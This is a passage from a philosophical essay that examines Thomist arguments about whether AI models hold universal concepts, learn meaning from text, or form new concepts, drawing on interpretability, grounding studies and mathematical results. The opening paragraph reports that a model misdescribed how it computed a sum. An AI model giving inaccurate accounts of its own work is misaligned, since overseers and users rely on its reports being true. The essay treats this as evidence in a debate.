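A feature that works for sums, star tables and bibliographies leaves out a great deal of individual detail, so it is hard to call it a picture of any one case. But it is closer to an entry in a memorised times table than to an understanding of addition. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which is not the method it used. Aquinas thinks the intellect can reflect on its own intelligible species, and there is no sign of that here, although people also misdescribe how they do things.

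The evidence about lookalikes is weak. Lindsey and colleagues say there is "often" a reason to expect a number ending in 5 when the addition feature is active, which leaves room for cases where the numbers only look as if they need adding. The method also gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. The readable network copies the original imperfectly, and the researchers take as given how the model moves information from one word to another. These examples show that a trained network can contain such features, but they do not show that most of what it does depends on them.

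### What kind of sign a feature is

Klima exempts words from his rule that material representations are singular, so the evidence counts against him only if features are not like words. If a feature were a conventional sign, its generality would come from people, and it would be no more evidence of what matter itself can represent than the ink in "dog" is. Klima says roughly this about all the information in a computer.

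In the debate with Pasnau, however, Klima counts an encoding as natural when causes produce it, as when heat discolours infrared-sensitive film. Training produced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" through a chain of causes, so by his own criterion the feature is a natural sign, like smoke.

He could reply that the training data were conventional, because somebody decided that "9" stands for nine. But the network that Nanda and colleagues trained would have done as well with 113 meaningless marks. It was never given the information that they were numbers or that they formed a circle. It recovered the circle from a table showing which mark goes with each pair. The people who made that table understood addition, but a pair of gears could have produced the same table, and the network would have learned the same thing from it.

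A Thomist might then accept that features are natural signs but insist that they are singular. Smoke in general goes with fire in general, but this smoke is a sign of this fire. Likewise, a particular prompt activates the addition feature each time, so each activation is a sign of something in that prompt. This is true, but the same argument would make human thoughts singular too. The child also thinks about dogs on particular occasions, perhaps because one has just barked, and Aquinas doesn't conclude that the thought is about only that dog.

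It is harder to answer a Thomist who says the network merely conforms to a rule. A planet follows an ellipse without representing one. Unlike the planet, the network has an intermediate result that varies with the sum, and its answer depends on that result. But the same is true of a mechanical adding machine, where the position of a wheel varies with the sum. Some people will say the wheel represents the sum in a modest way, and others will say it does so only for the person who reads it. The second group can say the same about the network. Klima's three marks don't settle the disagreement, because they describe what a universal representation does, not what makes something a representation.

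Someone who rejects Klima's rule doesn't have to claim that features are formal signs, a term Poinsot reserves for the forms of a knowing power. A material thing could carry general information even if nothing in the machine knew anything through it.

### Whether a physical process can fix a function

The American philosopher James Ross tried to show that no physical process can be the whole of a thought, whatever features it has. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, puts the argument like this:

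1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring a number and drawing a valid conclusion. It is determinate if there is a fact about which of these someone is doing. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, uses an example from Kripke. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If nobody has ever typed a number above 56 into a certain calculator, everything it has done fits "quus" as well as "plus". More sums would not settle which operation it performs, because some other rule will always agree with addition on all the sums so far. Ross holds that even an infinite number of cases would not exclude every rival. For example, an infinite series of sums might include only even numbers. In contrast,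 he holds that a person who adds is adding and not applying "quus".

The obvious reply is to look inside the calculator. A machine that computes "quus" would need a part that checks whether a number is above 56, so a calculator without one isn't computing "quus". The calculator's past outputs may fit many rules, but its mechanism determines what it would do with other numbers. Research on neural networks supports this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers got different mechanisms for the same kind of addition by changing the training settings, and could tell the mechanisms apart by examining them.

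A defender of Ross can answer that real machines never follow a rule perfectly. Calculators wear out, and all of them fail on numbers too long for the display. We can use physics to describe what the machine does in such cases, but not to determine whether it is adding incorrectly or computing a different function correctly.

In the clock-like network, for example, the trigonometric formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. We might say that the network follows the formula with a little noise, or that it follows some messier rule exactly. When Nanda and colleagues replaced its scores with those from the formula, its average error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of what it had been. That is a good reason to call the remainder noise, but error is measured against the right answers, which the researchers knew because they had set the task.

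So Ross is right that we can't tell from a physical description alone which results are mistakes. It is less clear that an immaterial intellect would do better. People also make mistakes in long sums, and nobody has added more than a finite number of pairs. Calling a woman's thought immaterial doesn't explain what makes it a case of "plus", because an immaterial state could presumably be a case of "quus" as easily as a physical one could. A Thomist may say that her intellect has the form of addition itself, which needs no interpretation. This answers the question if sameness of form explains what thoughts are about. But if aboutness is basic, as Brower and Brower-Toland read Aquinas, the Thomist has no explanation either, and a materialist could equally say that some physical processes are simply determinate.

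Answering Ross by denying that people ever really add would be a mistake, because anyone who uses the difference between "plus" and "quus" to make that point has already understood it. The weak part of his argument is therefore his claim about physical processes. He shows that their outputs fit more than one rule, and that calling something a mistake requires a standard. He would also have to show that nothing physical could supply the standard.

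### What would settle the point

Because Klima claims only a natural necessity, an experiment could count against him if both sides agreed beforehand on what result would do so. The network would have to learn without words, labels or captions, so that nobody could attribute its generality to human concepts. It could, for example, learn only from video recorded by a robot moving around a town. Researchers could look for a feature that responds to dogs from every angle and in every light, including breeds that were not in the training video, but does not respond to wolves, foxes or stuffed toys. They could then alter the feature and see whether the network's predictions about how the animal will move change accordingly.

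The test must not be stricter for machines than for people. As Pasnau explains, Aquinas thinks that we rarely if ever grasp the essence of a material thing and usually make do with reliable signs of it. People had a concept of fish for thousands of years even though they counted whales as fish, so a robot should not fail the test for mistaking an unusually realistic toy for the real thing.

If networks kept confusing lookalikes that small children can tell apart, however much video they were given, Klima's rule would gain some support. If they succeeded, a Thomist could give up the rule or add that a true universal must also be understood by a mind. Adding that requirement would preserve the conclusion that machines have no universals, but Klima would then have to show that matter can't understand before he could argue from the universality of human concepts to the immateriality of the intellect.

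## Whether text alone can give knowledge of things

The first large language models were trained on billions of words, with no images or other sensory data. A network trained only on a robot's video would have the opposite limitation, with many images of dogs but no words. Aquinas discussed a related problem in the 1250s, when he asked how a pupil can learn anything from a teacher, who mostly offers words.

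### Learning what a stone is from a word

The third objection Aquinas considers in *Question Eleven* of *De Veritate* ("On Truth") involves a teacher who uses the word "stone". If the pupil already knows what a stone is, he learns nothing from the word. If he doesn't, he can't know what the word means, so he still learns nothing.

This argument goes back to Augustine of Hippo (d. 430), who concluded that signs can only direct our attention and that we learn from a truth within the mind. Rituparna Roy and Paula Oliveira e Silva apply his view to language models in *Words Without Knowledge* (Blog of the APA, 2026) and conclude that models use signs very efficiently without understanding any of them.

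Aquinas replies that a pupil partly knows what he is about to learn. To learn what a man is, he must already know what an animal is, or a substance, or at least what it is to be something, which everyone knows. A child who has the concepts of thing, hardness and ground can learn from words that a stone is a hard thing found in the ground. In the same way, the doctor could learn about insulin from a textbook because she already knew about blood and causes.

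In his eleventh reply, Aquinas goes further and says that a teacher's words, "heard or seen in writing", can cause knowledge just as things outside the mind can, because the agent intellect draws intelligible species from both. He adds that words are even better suited to this than things, since they are signs of what somebody has already understood. For example, the author of a page about dogs has already done some of the work of finding which features matter, which a child who meets a dog still has to do.

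All this depends on the pupil having a power of his own. Aquinas compares him to a sick man, whose body can recover by itself but recovers more easily with a doctor's help. He contrasts this with air, which in the physics of his day could turn into fire only if fire acted on it. If pupils were like air, nobody could discover anything without a teacher. So Aquinas thinks that text can give knowledge of things, but only to a learner with an active power to use it.

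Colton argues in *Aquinas and Poinsot (John of St. Thomas) on Instruments, Signs, and Teaching* that the pupil is the principal cause of his own understanding and uses the teacher's signs as instruments. The pupil's intellect produces the act of understanding, while the signs determine that he understands insulin and not glucose. On this account, a dead author's book can still be an instrument because the reader uses it. Likewise, a patient who learns something from a model's answer is the principal cause of that learning. It doesn't follow that the model learned anything from the books it was trained on.

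Training looks more like fire acting on air, since a separate program changes the network's weights. But a trained model can take in something new from a text without changing its weights. If someone gives it the definition of an invented word such as "brell", it can use that definition to sort seesaws from violins. It uses what it already has to make sense of the definition, which is how Aquinas describes a pupil. A Thomist could object that the model got this ability from outside, but Aquinas thinks human beings got theirs from outside too, from God.

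Aquinas adds a restriction that seems to limit what people, too, can know from text. If a teacher doesn't show how a claim follows from principles that the pupil can see to be true, the pupil gains only opinion or faith. A patient who reads in a textbook that insulin lowers glucose, and accepts it on trust, doesn't know it in this strict sense. Text meets this standard best in mathematics, where a written proof can contain every step, and where contact with physical things also seems to matter least.

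### Form without meaning

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. The intention is about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. A training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a model cannot learn the pairs from it.

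Their best-known example is an octopus that taps an undersea cable through which two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages. The octopus knows nothing about life on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful advice.

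Current models' sensible advice about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the models' training text contains a great deal about bears. A commenter on Blog of the APA makes a better objection. Some philosophers hold that knowing what words mean is mastering the rules for their use, and that a learner could master those rules from text alone. In their octopus example, Bender and Koller assume that these philosophers are wrong.

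Another of Bender and Koller's examples is easier to test. They imagine a model trained on English text and on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a picture of several dogs and asks how many are jumping. They thought the model obviously could not answer.

Gaining knowledge of things from text alone is difficult, but not impossible in principle. Suppose we know that Ash is 10 kilometres from Birch, Birch is 20 from Cedar, and Ash is 25 from Cedar. We also have a map with three unlabelled dots, which are 2, 4 and 5 centimetres apart. Birch must be the dot that is 2 centimetres from one dot and 4 from the other. The nearer of those two is Ash and the farther is Cedar, so we can name all three without anyone pointing them out. If the towns were equally far apart, we could not use the distances to match the names to the dots.

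Text similarly shows which words belong close together, and photographs show which things look alike. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review the debate since Bender and Koller. They cite evidence that as vision and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they place close together and which far apart. They also cite Anders Søgaard's argument that a learner could probably work out what words refer to from such patterns. So the definition of meaning as pairs doesn't settle whether text alone can give knowledge of things, which depends on how closely the patterns in text match the patterns in things.

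### Lazzari's demand for contact

Lazzari (2023) constructs a case for a chatbot's soul, then uses Bender and Koller's argument against it. He points out that Aquinas's proof of an immaterial intellect starts from people who abstract universals from things outside them. Without contact with such things, he says, the proof would support only the recognition of particulars and patterns, which animals are also capable of. A chatbot can produce the sentence "The book is blue", but it doesn't attribute blueness to any book.

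In a footnote, he accepts that his test excludes some human speech too. A tourist who has memorised a phrase has something to say but isn't predicating in the foreign language, and a toddler who repeats "yes" to get food may not be predicating at all. Applying the same test to people and machines makes his position more consistent.

His demand fits *Question Eleven* only in part. Aquinas says that we know our first concepts through species abstracted from things we can sense, so a human learner needs some contact with things to begin. But he doesn't require new contact for every new concept, which leaves room for the doctor, who learned most of what she knows about insulin by reading. If he did require it, his reply about words "seen in writing" would make no sense.

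It is also unclear how much contact with things a learner needs to begin. The most basic concept Aquinas mentions is being, which a learner could presumably get from anything. A girl with an ordinary human intellect might, from birth, experience nothing but raised dots under her fingers. She could still notice that something is there, that there is one dot or several, and that this row is the same as the last. By Aquinas's account, she would have the beginnings of what a teacher needs in a pupil. She would find it much harder to learn what a dog is, but that would be because she had too little material, not because she had no contact with things.

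A text-only model also receives something from outside, namely text that people wrote about real things. To deny that this helps, Lazzari has to say that the model lacks the girl's power to use it, and he does add that statistical calculation is not abstraction. But then his argument depends almost entirely on the missing power rather than on the missing contact with things.

### What models learn from text

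*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests a way to study this without first deciding what meaning is. Researchers can compare a learner that has had contact with things with one that has had only text. If they measure no difference, there is little reason to think the contact mattered for the concepts they tested.

The first results came from models that are small by today's standards. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) summarises two of them. In 2021, researchers found that language models arrange colour words in roughly the way people perceive the colours, with words for similar colours close together. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described simple grids in text, gave text-only models examples of some direction words, and tested them on others. The models could generalise spatial directions such as "left" and "right", although they had never seen or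 moved through a space.

A larger comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), gave a less favourable result. It used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales were not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand and arm. The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

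They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. This table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Model | Trained on images | Not about the senses (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

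The text-only models never matched people on the senses or on movement. Training on images seemed to help most on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of that relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues say they couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

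A model could also know more about smells than its ratings show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later experiment in which researchers trained models further on some of the human ratings, and the models' other ratings improved substantially. The models may already have had much of the relevant information and needed to learn how to use the scale. Or the human ratings may have taught them what people report about their senses, in which case they were again learning from other people's descriptions.

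### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind have some knowledge of colours, although Aquinas's argument against inborn species relied on the claim that they have none. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. *Consensus Paper* reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

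Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) examined the limits of this knowledge in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They measured how closely the blind and sighted groups agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, giving higher scores to features that people described briefly and in the same terms.

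| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on the colour of animals. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but the blind participants formed no such groups. Colour is the easiest feature to describe, so they should have done best on it if they had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions.

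Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Their blind participants gave bats the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. Such inference works for shape and texture but not for colour, which is less closely tied to kind.

This result fits Aquinas's account of knowledge better than his own remark about the blind does. He thinks that the intellect knows what things are, while colour is the special object of sight. Brown is also, in his terms, an accident of a dog, since a dog could lack it and still be a dog. Language was a good source for what follows from an animal's nature but a poor one for what only the eyes take in. The text-only models in Xu and colleagues' experiment also did better on what doesn't depend on the senses.

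The comparison is limited because blind people can touch and hear. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* treats them as an apparent problem for Aristotle's claim that thinking requires phantasms. A Thomist can answer that they have plenty of phantasms from their other senses, and can use these to understand what people tell them about sight. For example, they know from touch that a property can cover a whole surface and vary by degrees. A text-only model can no more sense hardness or loudness than it can sense red. The evidence from blindness therefore suggests that words can extend knowledge well beyond what a learner has sensed, but not that they can replace the senses altogether.

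### Pictures and robots

Lazzari wrote that current chatbots had no source of information outside language. Training on images has changed that for the leading models. A photograph, like a hoofprint, is a trace of the thing itself, so a Thomist can't easily treat it as more text. Pictures also seem to be enough for children to learn what a whale is, since most who know have seen one only in pictures.

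But *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), which tested how well models recognize contrasts between sensory properties, found that those trained on images did no better than the corresponding text-only models, and sometimes did worse. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best score, 72.21 per cent.

Xie and Alanwar found something similar when they gave six models an image and a text that disagreed. As one source became less reliable, the models correctly relied more on the other, but they adjusted by only 11 to 82 per cent of the ideal amount. Many of their answers copied the text. A model that uses the caption to answer a question about a photograph of a dog has no more contact with the dog than a reader of the caption has.

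Robots provide a stricter test, because if a robot reaches for a ball and misses, the mistake is visible whatever the model writes. Anthropic reports that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can navigate and handle objects when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. In another Anthropic experiment, with a robot dog, Claude Opus 4.7 did every task that a human team had completed, at least ten times faster.

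Success at a task still doesn't prove that the robot's words are connected with the things around it. Xie and Alanwar also studied systems trained to control robots from a camera image and a written instruction. When only the instruction indicated what to do, one system carried it out in 97 per cent of trials. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had always appeared with the same task during training. When the researchers changed the instruction in those scenes, the same kind of system never carried out the new one. It had learned to go by the layout and ignore the words, although an observer would have thought it understood them before the instruction changed.

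So Lazzari can no longer object that chatbots have no contact with things, but he can still ask whether a given model connects a given word with what its camera records. Researchers can test this by giving the model words that don't match the recording. He also objects that a model correlates parts of its data and never recognises the whole of what it is shown. He grants that this correlation involves "a kind of predication and categorization", so the disagreement here is about abstraction, and adding cameras won't settle it.

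### Knowledge without contact

Aquinas holds that angels know things without any contact with them, through species that God gives them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, Jude Chua Soo Meng asks whether programmers might likewise give a machine its species through the training data. Lazzari answers that they don't, because the model only calculates how likely one piece of data is to go with another. He says this is neither human abstraction nor the direct reception of a form that angels have.

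Lazzari's description of training is accurate, but it doesn't explain why a likeness produced by calculation couldn't be a likeness of things. Aquinas's account of where the angels' species come from offers a better reason. God made dogs according to his idea of a dog, and the angel's species comes from the same idea, so the angel can't have been misinformed. Programmers have no such idea to give a model. They pass on what other people wrote, including the mistakes, and many of them couldn't say what the model has learned from it.

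The essay on angels in Public Discourse instead compares models to angels. Aquinas thought that angels who appear to people only imitate the sounds of speech, and the essay says a model's output seems to be the same sort of imitation. This is a strange comparison for a sceptic to make, because an angel understands what it wants to convey.

### A test with ten colours

An experiment could show how much text contributes to knowledge of things. Researchers would train one model on ordinary text, after removing the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, since these would reveal the answers. They would train a second model on the same text with the colour words shuffled at random, so that "red" appeared as often beside "grass" as beside "blood". They would then give both models a simple camera and the names of ten colours, each with a sample, and test them on a hundred other colours whose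 names had appeared in the training text but never with a sample.

If the first model named most of the new colours correctly and the second did no better than chance, the first must have learned from ordinary text how colours are related, and had lacked only a few links between words and colours. Bender and Koller would then be wrong that a learner can learn nothing about things from form alone. If both models did equally badly, Bender and Koller's argument would be much stronger, at least for colour. Researchers could repeat the test with textures or sounds, where the results may differ.

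Neither result would settle whether the model knows what red is. But after a clear success, a Thomist could no longer base the argument on the model's lack of contact with things. They would have to explain what a blind person can do, and the model can't, with a description of a sunset.

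## Whether models form concepts that their training texts lacked

Someone born blind who learns about sunsets from other people acquires concepts those people already had. But somebody must have formed each concept first, and Klima thinks only human beings can do this. His argument uses four features of natural languages. He grants machines the first two, generativity and compositionality, which allow speakers to build endless new sentences from familiar words. Productivity is speakers' ability to add words that are simple in both form and meaning, such as "dog", whose meaning, unlike that of "brown dog", doesn't follow from the meanings of other words. Malleability is their ability to give existing words new meanings at will.

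Klima denies that a machine can use a language with all four features. He thinks only an immaterial intellect can form a universal, so he concludes that an AI system "will never form new concepts". In his view, it can only re-process concepts that people have formed, perhaps faster and without getting tired.

Feser thinks the machine's method settles the question, whatever the machine produces. Klima also argues from what a computer is, but he ends with a 2022 prediction that we can compare with what models have produced since.

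### What would count as a new concept

Klima admits that this limit on machines may look small, because Aquinas's argument is about the simple concepts that children form from their own experience before they can talk. People don't usually consider it creative for a toddler to form the concept of a dog. But Klima suggests that this ability explains why a human baby learns to speak and a chimpanzee raised in the same home doesn't.

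Children also learn through language the concepts that earlier generations formed. Any speaker can also extend a concept by analogy or metaphor, as Klima does when he calls concepts malleable. He calls this secondary abstraction and thinks it is the source of new ideas in science, philosophy and poetry. Because it presupposes the primary abstraction that gives a child the concept of a dog, he concludes that machines can't do it either.

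That last step needs more argument. Klima himself says that people can endow AI systems with concepts that humans have already formed, so a system might start from those and extend them. To rule this out, he would have to show that nothing can extend a concept by analogy unless it could also have formed such concepts from scratch.

Klima predicts that machines won't form simple concepts from experience and that they won't extend old concepts by analogy. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, which can test only the prediction about analogy, because mathematicians define nearly all their concepts in terms of earlier ones. A prime number, for instance, is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A concept can be new even if it has a definition, since otherwise hardly any mathematician would ever have had a new concept.

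A new concept is different from a new sentence or a new conclusion. "The plumber gave his aunt a prime number of pears" is probably a new sentence, but it contains no discovery. When Euclid showed that there is no largest prime, he reached a new conclusion from principles that people already accepted. Around 1830 the French mathematician Évariste Galois formed a new concept. To find out which equations have solutions that a formula can express, he studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions, and he called certain collections of these rearrangements groups. Mathematicians can define a group in older terms, but hardly anyone before Galois had picked groups out as something to think about.

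### How a new sentence can have an old meaning

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine "bibliotechnism", their name for the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They developed this view from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans defended a broader version in *Science* in 2025. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand, but none of them set that price, and nobody supposes that the market has a concept of wheat. So a cultural technology can produce something that no person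 had in mind.

On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the name "Shakespeare" in the 423rd copy of a biography refers to the poet because a chain of causes leads back to the biography's author. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if a page blew into a faulty photocopier, the copies would still be about Shakespeare. They call this kind of borrowed meaning "derivative meaning". But a model also writes sentences that aren't copies of anything, so they need to explain how those sentences could borrow meaning.

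Their explanation begins with much simpler programs. Suppose a program copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but a sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 1564" would be an accident, like letters formed by windblown sand. A program that chooses each word by looking at the one before it does slightly better. It might write "Shakespeare wrote plays", but only because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote", without connecting the playwright with the plays.

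Suppose a program takes a real sentence about Shakespeare and replaces his name with another from its texts. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new, but clearly means something. The program takes the words from one place and the structure that joins them from another, and it reliably preserves both.

Grammatical structure alone is not enough to give a model's sentences derivative meaning, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model also has to preserve intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model passes on intelligibility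 much as a photocopier passes on the shapes of letters, so even a sentence nobody has written before can have derivative meaning.

This account supports Klima because it shows in detail how a machine could write new sentences without any new concepts. It doesn't depend on Aquinas, and it applies to false sentences as easily as to true ones.

### A name for a new chimney

Invented names are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person and describe their life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight is plainly Robespierre, but if nobody had called him that before, the name can't have borrowed its reference from earlier uses.

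Their other example is harder to explain away because the object itself is new. They describe asking a model to draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and talk about them. Suppose the model draws a house, calls its chimney "Orvid", and writes "Orvid is taller than the door." If the chimney is four characters high and the door is three, the sentence seems true. No training text could have mentioned this chimney, since it didn't exist until the model drew it.

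If the model has no intentions, "Orvid", its name for a chimney, must get its reference from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people, including the model's raters, designers and users. The raters, who judged the model's answers during training, may have made it more helpful, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could name a chimney too. If the reference came from the designers' intentions, it would depend too much on why they built the model. The user who typed the request may have intended "Orvid" to refer to whatever part the model chose. But a program that generates random requests might produce the same request by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to the chimney.

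They think the most promising view is that readers supply the reference, but this view makes too many things meaningful. They imagine a species of frog that croaks only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain" to English speakers. A listener could learn about tomorrow's weather from the frog, but the frog has not used an English word.

Their answer to the random request is only a judgement about an imaginary case, and someone who thinks models borrow all their meaning could reject it by saying that "Orvid" refers to nothing until a person reads it. Poinsot would say the same of any conventional sign that nobody is aware of.

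Lederman and Mahowald also describe a simpler solution, that the model intended "Orvid" to name the chimney. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by assuming that it has them. A good explanation is easy to use and makes accurate predictions in many different situations. If we suppose that a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will go to the café, stop after a few cups and perhaps want more tomorrow. Supposing that an apple wants to fall doesn't help us predict much, because we have no separate way to tell when it wants to. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists have a case that attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models explains their behaviour well. They don't claim that interpretationism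 is true, and they stress that it doesn't require a system to be conscious or even intelligent. So a model could have intentions in this sense without knowing anything in Aquinas's sense.

These names matter less to the dispute about concepts than they seem to. "Orvid" is a new sign, simple in form and meaning, so the model has been productive strictly by Klima's definition. But it names a single chimney, and the model had learned the concept of a chimney from people. Klima is concerned with general words like "dog". A model can also easily coin a general word, but if it explains the word by a definition, as one would explain "brell", the word's meaning is a combination of older concepts.

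### An algorithm and a proof

Models have reached many new conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its internal Claude models had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input. 3-SAT is the problem of determining whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each about three of the variables. Thirty variables have more than a billion possible settings, and each further variable doubles the number. Many computer scientists had assumed that, for any method, the time needed must grow by some fixed factor with each added variable. With the new algorithm, the average factor per variable falls towards 1 as the problems get larger.

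A month later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

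Alpöge has described how he and Claude divided the work. He had in mind an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related theorem about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at each solution. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2, and one can tell because its first two derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree 300 has at most 300 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at every solution, the equation has at most 30 solutions.

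Mathematicians can't differentiate whole numbers in this way, so Alpöge needed a substitute for repeated zeros. He and Claude considered applying a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X steps to deal with the primes up to X, with each step replacing one repetition. Liu (2026) uses a chain of this kind in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, where the number of steps is √x rounded up to a power of 2. When x is 10,000, √x is 100 and the chain has 128 steps.

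Letting a chain of theta lifts stand in for repeated zeros extends an old concept by analogy to a place where it doesn't strictly apply, which Klima calls secondary abstraction. The case isn't a clean test, though, because Alpöge says that he guided the work towards a situation like Stepanov's before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. The proof is therefore good evidence that a model can carry an analogy further than an expert could, but weaker evidence that a model can come up with the analogy.

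### What mathematicians have found in the proof

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The neuroscientist Zador reports this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and adds that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. The program sorted whole files by their names and the names of the results in them, so the numbers are rough, but they fit Tao's suggestion about connecting separate areas.

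Liu's version also makes it unlikely that the proof contains a simple concept in Klima's sense. It covers the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions, and it relies "solely on results from the existing mathematical literature". Lean also supports this conclusion, because a Lean proof without added assumptions has to define every new term using earlier ones. But a mathematician could also write out Galois's theory in older terms, so this evidence shows only that whatever is new in the proof has a definition, as mathematical concepts normally do.

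It is harder to tell whether the proof contains a concept like Galois's groups, which mathematicians found worth picking out and reusing. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would expect few such concepts. They argue that proofs should contain ideas that people can grasp and share, and that the AI proofs have not supplied them. Early reactions supported this. Alpöge published a short note with the code rather than a paper, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that his outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's length also made it hard to understand. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge put a written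 version at about 60,000 pages and suspected that most of the argument was unnecessary.

Mathematicians made progress quickly, though. Liu's account runs to about 700 pages and follows a shorter arrangement of the argument by another mathematician, Sernau. On 29 November, nine days after the announcement, Liu and AxiomMath separately released proofs for further families of number systems. According to Liu, both proofs use the same "theta-lift determinant strategy" but reach the result in quite different ways. A named strategy that different people can apply to new problems is a candidate for a new concept, so De Toffoli and Duede's verdict looks premature. But Liu had help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so this doesn't clearly show what human readers can get from the proof by themselves.

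Even if no human had understood any of the proof, Claude might still have formed a concept, since people sometimes have a good idea and explain it badly. The fact that people understand the proof now also doesn't show that Claude understood it then.

### Chess concepts without human games

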